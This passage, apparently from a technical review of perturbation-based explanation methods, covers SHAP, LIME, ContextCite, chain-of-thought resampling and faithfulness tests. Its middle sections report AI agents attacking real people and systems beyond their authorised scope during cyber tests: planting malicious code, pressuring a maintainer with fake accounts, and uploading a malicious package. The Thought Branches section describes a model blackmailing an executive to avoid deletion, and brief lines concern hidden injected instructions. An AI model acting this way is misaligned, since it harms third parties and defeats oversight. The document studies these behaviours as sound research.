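Trained networks might still have enough regularity for the scores to work in practice. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, including one of credit applications and one of wines, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores predicted this in two tasks:

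- **Recourse** means finding a change that would improve a person's outcome. The rule predicted that a higher value would raise the output if the feature's score was above a threshold.
- **Spurious features** are ones that a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The rule predicted a strong response if the size of the score, regardless of sign, was above a threshold.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test, whatever the threshold. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

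The recourse results are better evidence about the rule than about the scores. In a model that multiplies income by a positive weight $w$, the SHAP score of income is $w$ times the applicant's distance from the average income. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score, which under the rule means that a higher income would not help. The rule would therefore fail for about half of all applicants even in a perfectly linear network, although dividing the score by the distance from the average would give the correct slope. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. No value is below the minimum, so in a linear model the score never has the wrong sign. Bilodeau and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that the scores are read this way in published applications, which makes the experiment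 a fair test of common practice.

The image results are hard to apply to ordinary explanations. Each feature was a single pixel, but the SHAP software estimated the scores by blocking out groups of pixels. Such scores could be useless for predicting the effect of making one pixel slightly brighter but still be useful for finding an important patch.

LIME's good results on tabular data do not carry over to the version of LIME that removes words or patches. In these experiments, LIME added a little random noise to the features and fitted a linear function to the outputs, so it estimated the local slope without removing anything.

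### Which questions the theorem covers

The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not be complete. But LIME can have the same weakness when it removes features. With one feature and a single replacement $r$, an uncapped linear fit passes through both outputs, so the coefficient is $m(x) - m(r)$, which equals the Shapley value and does not depend on the slope at $x$. The theorem also does not cover the on-manifold version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but say that it would need a different proof.

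A feature must also have more than a few possible values. This excludes the cancer trials, because a trial either applies an eligibility criterion or drops it. It also excludes a word that the method either keeps or replaces with a fixed token. If the input has only one such word, its Shapley value is the change in output when the method replaces it. If there are several, interactions can give a word that matters a score of zero, as in the XOR model. Eligibility criteria can interact in the same way, so the conclusion about the cancer trials is still unsafe.

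More fundamentally, the theorem concerns how the output responds to small changes in the input, which Shapley values are not designed to measure. A score of zero correctly shows that the output at $x = 0$ equals the average over −1 and 1, but it does not show what happens when the input moves slightly away from zero. The theorem is best understood as a proof that the very common practice of reading the scores this way is unjustified.

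Researchers have since looked for conditions under which explanations do constrain a model's behaviour. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how a plausible model could behave. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and gradients are uninformative when it could be any differentiable function. SHAP becomes informative if the tree's depth is limited, and gradients become informative if the function's gradients and curvature are small.

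The result about gradients also corrects the claim in the earlier paper by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients always reveal whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. In their proof, what counts as "sufficiently small" depends on the model. For any fixed size of change, a function can be flat at $x$ and rise sharply just beyond $x$, so that its gradient at $x$ is the same as a constant function's.

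With a limit on curvature, the score can show the direction of the model's response. Suppose the input is 0, the only baseline value is 1, and the slope of $m$ changes by at most $C$ per unit. The score is $\phi = m(0) - m(1)$, and the slope at 0 must lie within $C/2$ of $-\phi$. If the score is larger than $C/2$ in size, the direction of the response is certain. But $C$ cannot be determined from the score, so the network has to be shown separately to be smooth enough. The baseline also matters even when there is no curvature, since the three models in the table above are all straight lines and cannot be distinguished by their scores.

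### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters anywhere in a range of width $\delta$, one can try $n$ random values from the range and answer "yes" if any of them changes the output. This rule never gives a false "yes". If the output cannot change by more than $L$ per unit, the rule detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability at least

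$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

because the output must differ from its original value over a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ long. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each query has at least a 20% chance of landing in that stretch, and 11 queries give a 91% chance of detection.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would take about 20,000 queries for a 90% chance of detection. Their formula puts the chance per query at $0.4^{10}$, which is correct only if the largest change occurs well inside the range. If it occurs when all ten pixels change as much as possible, the stretch of each pixel's range that allows detection is half as long, so the chance per query is $0.2^{10}$ and the test needs about 22 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues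 also prove that no other way of choosing queries can avoid the exponential growth if the model could be any function of this kind.

Narrower questions take far fewer queries to answer. Checking whether the model would give a particular scan the same diagnosis without its watermark takes two queries, one with the watermark and one without. The test still needs a suitable replacement for the watermark, but it does not have to summarise the model's behaviour on thousands of other masks.

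### Replaying a security incident

Researchers have used direct tests of this kind to investigate why an AI agent attacked someone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model instead tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

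In its written reasoning, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". This suggests that it attacked because it treated the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by changing the information available to the model:

1. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced it with a summary. AI agents routinely continue from such summaries when a task outgrows the amount of text they can process.
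2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
3. They added up to 16 clarifications. One stated that the attack would affect real people, another that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and another that the model had found the account through a chance keyword match. They based some of the edits on the model's own arguments, and removed details that it had cited as evidence of a simulation.
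4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the responses to its commands.
5. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summary and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

They ran this 25 times at each of nine clarification counts, from 0 to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. With only about four, it already answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. If its actions had depended on this information in the way its reasoning suggested, the attack rate should have fallen as clarifications were added.

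Järviniemi and colleagues then told the model, in a new section of the summary, not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. The model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Importance scores for the original transcript could not have helped answer this question, because masking cannot remove crucial information that the transcript never contained. Computing the scores would also have required far more computation. A LIME run with 5,000 masks would need 5,000 continuations of up to 50 turns, compared with 225 for the replays of each model.

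If all 25 runs with 16 clarifications ended in an attack, the true attack rate is probably above 89% but may still be below 100%. A rate that starts at 100% also cannot show small effects. The clarifications may have made the model somewhat less inclined to attack without changing the outcome of any run, just as a large fall in log-odds can leave a probability near 1.

### Two causes in a second set of incidents

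Anthropic used the same approach in a September 2026 assessment of other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In its reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the task. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so information about authorisation did affect this model's behaviour.

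In another of these incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its first report, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated, because the models had repeatedly written that they were. In the reruns, clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

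### What an edit changes

An edit to a prompt rarely changes only one thing, so when behaviour changes, it can be hard to tell which part of the edit was responsible. Some of AISI's 16 clarifications stated that the maintainer was real, some that the attack was unauthorised, and some that it would not help to solve the task. The attack rate did not fall, and the variety of clarifications strengthens this result because none of these facts was enough to stop the model. Attacks did fall, from 25 to 3, with the extra section. That section stated that the maintainers were real and out of scope, prohibited the attack and asked the model to reverse its earlier actions, so the drop does not show which of these mattered.

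One could separate the effects by adding each statement in only some runs. AISI's replays already used random selections of the clarifications, much as LIME uses random masks, but Mythos 5's behaviour did not vary, so there were no effects to separate. The method would be more useful for a model that attacks in only some runs.

Edits can also make a prompt contradict itself. In AISI's replays, the summary still listed a malicious code change among the next steps, even when an extra section ruled the attack out. In one run where the model continued anyway, it discussed the contradiction in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that limits on a task would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

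The starting point of a replay limits what it can explain. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 original runs. The replays began partway through one of those nine, after the model had posted a bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. They show that information about the maintainer did not stop an attack already under way, but the same information might have prevented one at the start. The replays also do not identify the cause of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks over weighing evidence fairly, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

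The gap between a model's answers and its actions can depend on how researchers word the question. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack even though they answered that it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Finally, a model may recognise that a replay is artificial. It may then attack because nobody can get hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it is, or hold back because it thinks its conduct is being tested, which makes it look safer. In only 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 mentioned that its command results might be simulated, so this probably does not explain its behaviour, although a model may not write down everything that influences it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned this possibility much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues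 left it out of their main analysis of the incident. In 89% of runs on a related set of 100 invented scenarios, it stated that its command results were fabricated.

Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replays, but its reasoning more often included the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real tasks.

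## Long prompts, generated text and written reasoning

When a model returns text instead of class probabilities, an analyst has to decide how to turn the text into a number and which parts of the prompt to remove. If the model samples its responses, the analyst also has to separate the effect of changing the prompt from the ordinary variation between responses. These decisions can determine which part of a prompt looks most important.

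### Turning a response into a number

Suppose the prompt is "Reply in French. The museum opens at nine. Tickets cost ten euros. When does the museum open?" and the model outputs "Le musée ouvre à neuf heures." The table gives invented leave-one-out scores for the first two sentences of the prompt under three value functions.

| Value function | "Reply in French." | "The museum opens at nine." |
|---|---|---|
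| Log-probability of the whole original response | 20 | 4 |
| Similarity in meaning between the new response and the original | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Log-probability of "neuf", given the words before it | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The probability of a whole response $R$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(R \mid x_S) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid x_S, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

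Removing the instruction to reply in French makes almost every token of the French response unlikely, while removing the opening time affects only "neuf" this way. The instruction therefore ranks first under this value function. Computing the function doesn't require generating new text, because the model only has to score the response it has already given.

The second value function does need a new response for every mask. If the mask removes the instruction, the model answers in English, but the meaning stays the same. If it removes the opening time, the model has to say it doesn't know. TokenSHAP, a version of SHAP for chatbots, measures similarity in this way, as Delaunay notes in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026).

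The third value function concerns one word and keeps the start of the response fixed. That start is already in French, so the instruction adds almost nothing. This can happen whenever a method explains one statement in a long response, because the fixed text may contain information from the sentence the method removed.

When a model makes a mistake, one can instead measure how strongly it prefers the wrong token to the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on 926 failures by small Qwen3 models. They traced the scores backwards through the network instead of perturbing the input, but that also requires choosing a number to explain. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the response went wrong and an alternative that put the model back on a correct path. They found a clean pair for 41% of the failures in mathematics,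 about 20% in coding and in following instructions, and 17% in long tasks for AI agents. Their criteria were strict, and a small model may fail even after its first mistake is corrected, but for most of these failures a single choice between two tokens was not a usable summary of what went wrong.

### Units and sampling noise

Suppose the museum prompt also contains the line "Doors: 9 a.m." Either statement of the opening time is then enough for the answer, as in an OR, so leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. If the two lines are treated as one feature, they get a high score. A unit that is too small can therefore hide redundant information, while a large unit such as a document doesn't show which sentence mattered.

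Delaunay gives a real example of how the summary and the scale can also change a ranking. The model is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Its input was a note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, both signs of a stroke. The note also mentioned that he wore reading glasses and had come by ambulance at a relative's insistence. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. The table lists the five highest-scoring words for each method.

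| Method | Highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
| Kernel SHAP on the probability | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| Kernel SHAP on the log-odds | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

No leave-one-out score was above 0.008, because each symptom was enough to keep the probability high when another was missing. Switching from probability to log-odds kept the same five words but changed their order. When a model is nearly certain, a large loss of evidence barely changes the probability. For example, a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Even so, log-odds brought no consistent improvement on natural text across six models. In tests with planted rules, they made OR interactions easier to recover and AND interactions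 harder.

Delaunay's decision models return identical numbers for identical queries. With a chatbot that returns only text, one would have to estimate the 0.987 by sampling. An estimate from 100 responses would have a standard error of 0.011, which is larger than any of the leave-one-out scores, so the ranking of the words would be mostly due to chance. The museum example has the same problem. If the model sometimes writes "Il ouvre à neuf heures" in response to the unchanged prompt, a drop of 0.1 in similarity may come from sampling rather than from the change to the prompt.

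### ContextCite

A method from 2024 avoids sampling noise by scoring a fixed response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, wanted to find the sentences in a long context, such as a set of news articles, that led a model to make a particular statement. Their method is close to LIME:

1. Let the model respond to the full context and choose a statement from the response.
2. Split the context into sentences and draw random masks, with every subset equally likely. Delete the sentences that a mask drops.
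3. For each mask, compute the probability of the original statement, given the remaining context, the question and the response up to that point.
4. Convert the probabilities to log-odds.
5. Fit a sparse additive surrogate with LASSO. The coefficients are the scores.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 masks, fewer than the number of coefficients it had to estimate. Such a fit can work if only a few sentences matter. In this case two did, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

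Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on a summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset. They removed one sentence at a time and counted how many removals changed the probability of the response by at least a factor of two. The count was usually small, but it misses information that appears twice, like the museum's opening time, because removing one copy leaves the other. Responses may therefore depend on more sentences than the count suggests.

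The main tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity at finding sentences whose deletion made the response less likely. Attention weights did nearly as well for Llama but poorly for Phi, so they were not a reliable substitute. ContextCite also ranked the effects of random deletions well. As with SPEX, this test was favourable because the deletions came from the same distribution as the masks used for fitting.

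The applications are more convincing because they don't depend on predicting the effects of masks. The researchers hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time. When Llama judged whether its own answers were correct, it did much better with only the top-scoring sentences than with the whole context. Answering again from those sentences also improved its accuracy. However, a hidden command to ignore everything else is easy to detect with single-feature scores because its effect doesn't depend on other sentences.

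ContextCite still needs a set of queries for every statement. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces computation by running leave-one-out on a smaller model instead of the large one, but the resulting scores only approximate the large model's own. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use the model's attention weights to predict the effects of removing sources. All three methods need more than the text that a typical API returns.

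### Methods for models behind an API

Rauba and colleagues need only text. Their comparison of batches of sampled responses, mentioned in the first section, is called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis. It has five steps:

1. Choose a token and find several tokens with similar embeddings to replace it.
2. Sample a batch of responses to the original prompt and a batch for each replacement.
3. Convert every response into an embedding, so that two responses with the same meaning count as close even if the wording differs.
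4. Compute the energy distance $2A - B - C$, where $A$ is the average distance between responses from different batches, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each batch.
5. Average the results over the replacements and over all the places where the token occurs, and report a p-value.

If responses from two different batches are 0.3 apart on average and responses within each batch are 0.1 apart, the energy distance is 0.4. If responses within each batch are also 0.3 apart on average, the energy distance is zero, even though the responses within each batch vary more.

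In one of Rauba and colleagues' examples, a model's legal advice depended mainly on the alleged crime. In another, the advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. They use such examples to illustrate their method and also test its settings, but they don't compare it with other methods because, they argue, no existing benchmark fits the task.

The scores depend on which replacements are available. A close neighbour of "nine" may be "ten", which changes the correct answer, while a close neighbour of "museum" may be "gallery", which changes very little. A high score for "nine" is therefore partly a result of what replaced it. Testing many tokens also produces false positives. In a prompt of 50 tokens that have no effect, two or three will typically have p-values below 0.05 by chance. With five replacements per token and 20 responses per batch, testing that prompt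 requires 5,020 responses.

The method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* needs no queries after training. The researchers collect prompts and responses from the model and train a surrogate to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones, including pairs with some sentences missing. They then use the surrogate to train a small network that selects the prompt sentences behind a given part of the response.

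This takes much less computation when someone needs many explanations of the same model, but it changes what the scores mean. The paper calls its approach observational, not causal. Both statements of the museum's opening time fit the response, so the network could select both even if the model had used only one. The researchers can also query the model on shortened prompts during training for evidence of what happens when a sentence is missing, but they found this unnecessary on standard benchmarks.

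### Images with text

Models that take images and text raise another question: did the model look at the picture? Asked about the colour of a green banana, it may respond "yellow" because bananas usually are. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* measures this tendency with Shapley values:

1. Treat each token of the question and each group of image patches as a feature, and leave the answer options and instructions in place.
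2. Record the model's probabilities for the answer options when it gets only the text, $p_{\text{text}}$.
3. For each mask, hide the removed features by editing the attention mask and record the new probabilities, $p_S$.
4. Measure how much closer the kept features bring the model to its text-only answer:

$$f(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_\varnothing) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

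5. Estimate the Shapley values with Kernel SHAP and combine the averages for text and image into one bias score.

A feature with a positive score pulls the model towards the text-only answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Computing one explanation with 1,500 masks took 23 seconds. A small network trained to predict the Shapley values took 0.13 seconds, and its bias scores had a correlation of about 0.99 with those from the slower method. This correlation is for the combined score, so the scores for individual patches and words may be less accurate.

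The researchers tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96% for the tenth of the answers with the lowest bias scores and 15% for the tenth with the highest. This relationship is partly built in, because the Shapley values add up to a measure of how close the final answer is to the text-only answer, and the dataset's designers chose questions for which common sense gives the wrong answer. Comparing the model's answers with and without the picture would catch many of the same errors with two queries. On two datasets of ordinary photographs, the bias score predicted the errors of Qwen3-VL-8B only modestly, with ROC-AUCs of 0.63 and 0.64.

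A search for instructions that lowered the bias score gave some further support. It corrected 113 of the 374 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong, while a fixed instruction corrected seven. The best instructions told the model to look at the image. But the questions were true-or-false and the search covered only wrong answers, so any instruction that changed an answer also corrected it. Fine-tuning gave better evidence, because training models on other data to lower the score raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points compared with the same training without that objective.

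### Resampling a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and each sentence in it can serve as a feature. Unlike a prompt, the chain is generated by the model, so deleting or rewriting a sentence leaves a text that the model would probably not have written. The model may also restore the missing idea as it continues.

An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. The importance of a sentence is then the change in the answers from before it to after it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared this with resampling, which lets the model write a new sentence at that point and continue in its own way. For each sentence $s_i$ they:

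1. kept the chain up to $s_i$ and sampled 100 continuations;
2. did the same with the chain cut off just before $s_i$, so that the model wrote a different sentence $t_i$ in its place;
3. kept only the continuations in which $t_i$ differed in meaning from $s_i$;
4. compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(s_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\text{answer} \mid t_i \not\approx s_i)\,\big\|\,p(\text{answer} \mid s_i)\big)$$

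If 80% of the answers are correct with the sentence and 40% without it, the importance is 0.38 nats.

The two approaches gave different results about which sentences matter. Forced answers gave more weight to calculations, while resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model makes a plan or reconsiders an earlier step. One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model started with 20, since each of the five hexadecimal digits corresponds to four binary digits. (The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary.) Suppose the model then decides to check its answer by another method. A forced answer right after that decision would still be 20, so the decision would get no credit and the calculation that follows would get all of it. Resampling gives credit to the decision, because without it the model might never do the calculation.

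This evidence comes from 20 chains on ten mathematics problems, all from one 14-billion-parameter model. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, because resampling can't detect an effect if the answer never changes. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of one chain takes about 14,400 continuations.

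Bogdan and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation, which blocks attention to one sentence and measures the change in the model's predictions for later ones. Its results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. They consider this substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) later compared the attention-based scores with annotated links between reasoning steps. The scores predicted these links no better than choosing the most recent steps. The annotated links describe how steps in the text relate to each other, which may differ from what the model uses, but neither comparison gives much reason to treat the attention-based scores as showing how the model's reasoning steps depend on each other.

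### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

The method from *Thought Anchors* made all types of sentence look about equally important, partly because a model often repeats an idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the chain, and called the number of attempts the idea's resilience. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (about 0.001 to 0.003 nats). Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them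 had a larger effect.

The result for plans is partly true by construction, because a model that never mentions a blackmail plan in its reasoning is unlikely to carry one out. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because sentences about self-preservation seem to explain the behaviour, yet the models usually blackmailed the executive without them. Macar and colleagues caution that this concerns only the written text, and that self-preservation could still play a role inside the network.

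They then tested whether inserting a sentence that expressed an idea such as doubt or ethical concern could prevent blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing. Some sentences came from the researchers, some from other models, and some from the same model in a different context. In the resampled version, the model wrote many candidates for that exact point in the chain, and the researchers picked one with the intended meaning. The table shows how often the insertion had no effect on the text just after it, and how often it changed the plan there.

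| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The final outcomes differed much more. Foreign sentences had close to no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while some resampled sentences eliminated the behaviour. Since most foreign sentences changed the plan at first, the models must often have returned to their original plan. Researchers who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that the reasoning had little influence on the decision.

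The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. A sentence that a model writes for a particular point in its reasoning may express doubt and also suggest something else to do. Because the chain before the insertion is the same in every condition, the inserted sentence did cause the difference, but it may have done so through content other than the doubt researchers selected it for.

Resampling also revealed effects spread across many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first part of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had slightly biased many steps. For instance,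 "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often. Removing one sentence at a time would show little of this effect.

One way to reduce the computation is to use many chains and resample each one only lightly. In a study of how Qwen3-8B assesses job applicants, the researchers generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified were among those that most often led to a rejection. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect of its own, because the model had already made the decision by then. A simple correlation would have overstated its importance, since a rejection followed it 99% of the time.

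### When edits do work

Later studies partly confirm that single edits show too little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted, paraphrased or replaced one reasoning step at a time and found no useful pattern in the effects. The paper attributes this to redundancy, because a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps.

But edits can also have large effects. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot controller that writes a short plan before it moves. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting a correct plan recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Inserting a wrong plan after a correct instruction lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. The effects may be large because the controller acts on its plan straight away, whereas a model with a long chain of thought has many sentences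 in which to correct an inserted one.

A model may also be able to detect when someone has altered its text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B could report when someone else had written the start of its answer, at least when that text narrowed an open question to a specific topic. A model may still react to an edit that it doesn't report.

### Do the problems grow with model size?

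There are good reasons to expect that they do. People give large models longer inputs. The agent tasks in the study by Tan and colleagues averaged 12,374 tokens, and the number of possible interactions grows far faster than the number of tokens. A larger model may also combine more features at once, and each query takes more computation. *ReasoningFlow* used models with 32 billion parameters for its attention experiments because larger ones didn't fit on the available hardware.

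On the other hand, large models are trained on more damaged and incomplete text, so they may respond more sensibly when words are missing. In the study of prompt templates described earlier, interactions were also more stable in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family.

Few experiments apply the same explanation method to models of different sizes. Delaunay ran Kernel SHAP on six decision models with 100 inputs each. The table gives comprehensiveness (the drop in probability when the top-ranked words are removed) and, for the medical notes, the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the clinical signs planted in the text.

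| Model | Parameters (billions) | Comprehensiveness | Share of clinical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.4 | 0.507 | 0.398 |
| Tev1 | 0.8 | 0.541 | 0.484 |
| d1 | 3 | 0.521 | 0.530 |
| Tev1 | 4 | 0.587 | 0.548 |
| Nimble | 9 | 0.602 | 0.578 |
| Clef-Flash | 9 | 0.483 | 0.509 |

These results give no evidence that explanations get worse with size. The two Tev1 models and Nimble all derive from the Qwen3.5 family, and both measures rise with size among them. But Clef-Flash also derives from that family, and its comprehensiveness is further from Nimble's than the smaller Tev1's is. Training may therefore matter more than size in this range. Training, or at least the software, also affects speed, since Nimble took more than five times as long per query as Clef-Flash.

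Neither measure isolates the quality of the explanation. A better model relies more on clinical signs, which raises the second measure even if the explanation method is no more accurate. Comprehensiveness can rise because a model's output changes more when the text is broken. The comparison also omits the study's largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

Other evidence is indirect. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* covers Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, but warns that average bias scores are not comparable between models, because each model's own text-only answer sets the scale. In *Thought Branches*, self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, one of which had 32 billion parameters and several more than 200 billion. This suggests that resampling can give consistent results at larger sizes, although the models also differed in design and training.

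There is too little evidence to say whether the distortions grow with model size. The computation needed clearly does for a given design, and the commercial models people most want to explain are also the least accessible. For open models, a simple and direct test would be to apply the same masks to several sizes from one family and compare the missingness bias and the surrogate's fit at each level of masking. None of the comparisons above includes these figures by model size.

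## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does. Researchers usually test this by removing the features the explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the output falls. Perturbation-based explanations are produced in the same way, by altering features and measuring the change in output, so the test can share their errors and fail to detect them.

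A test that removes features can confirm a wrong explanation. Sridhar and colleagues' brain-scan classifier switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches, so a test that blacks out those patches would confirm an explanation that wrongly ranks them as evidence for a tumour. If the test removes only one feature, no other method can score higher than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out's scores are the same drops in the model's output that the test measures.

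### ERASER

*ERASER* introduced the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures described in the first section and made this kind of test standard for text. It covers seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. For methods that score every token, it calculates both measures for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results.

The size of a drop means little on its own, since removing any words may cause one. *ERASER* therefore also reports results for random rankings. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random rankings. LIME did best on six of the seven datasets, but it had an advantage because, like the test, it works by removing words.

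On the film reviews, attention weights agreed better than LIME with the evidence that people had marked, but removing the words that attention ranked highest changed the output less than removing LIME's top-ranked words. Agreement with people is therefore a separate quality from faithfulness. The *ERASER* paper calls the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Searching for a high score

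If a good explanation is one that scores well on these tests, one can search for the mask with the best score. Hase and colleagues tried this with BERT models, allowing each method the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation. Random search tries random masks of the permitted size and keeps the best. Their own method, Parallel Local Search (PLS), starts from ten random masks and repeatedly makes small changes to each, keeping a change only if it improves the score.

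The table gives the results in percentage points for models with ordinary training. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Random search | PLS | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Random search | PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.00 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 82.18 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 2.15 | −0.58 | −1.17 | 52.02 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.07 | −17.05 | −20.76 | 47.60 | 42.81 | 56.31 |
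| FEVER | −0.24 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 33.86 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
| MultiRC | −5.20 | −7.42 | −10.17 | 39.75 | 35.29 | 39.95 |

PLS was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME beat random search in most comparisons on comprehensiveness but lost to it in nine of ten on sufficiency. Those ten comparisons included models fine-tuned on masked text.

This result looks bad for LIME, but LIME, unlike the search methods, does not optimise the test score directly. The negative values also suggest that a very good score can be a bad sign. On Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, PLS found fragments that made the model 21 points more confident than the full article did. Such fragments may reveal more about how the model reacts to broken text than about why it gave its original answer.

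Fine-tuning on masked text made high scores harder to get. On BoolQ, random search's comprehensiveness fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues argue that scores were higher before because masked text was unfamiliar to the model, which made it easier to find masks that drive its confidence to 0 or 1. They recommend PLS only for models with this extra training.

### Removing and retraining

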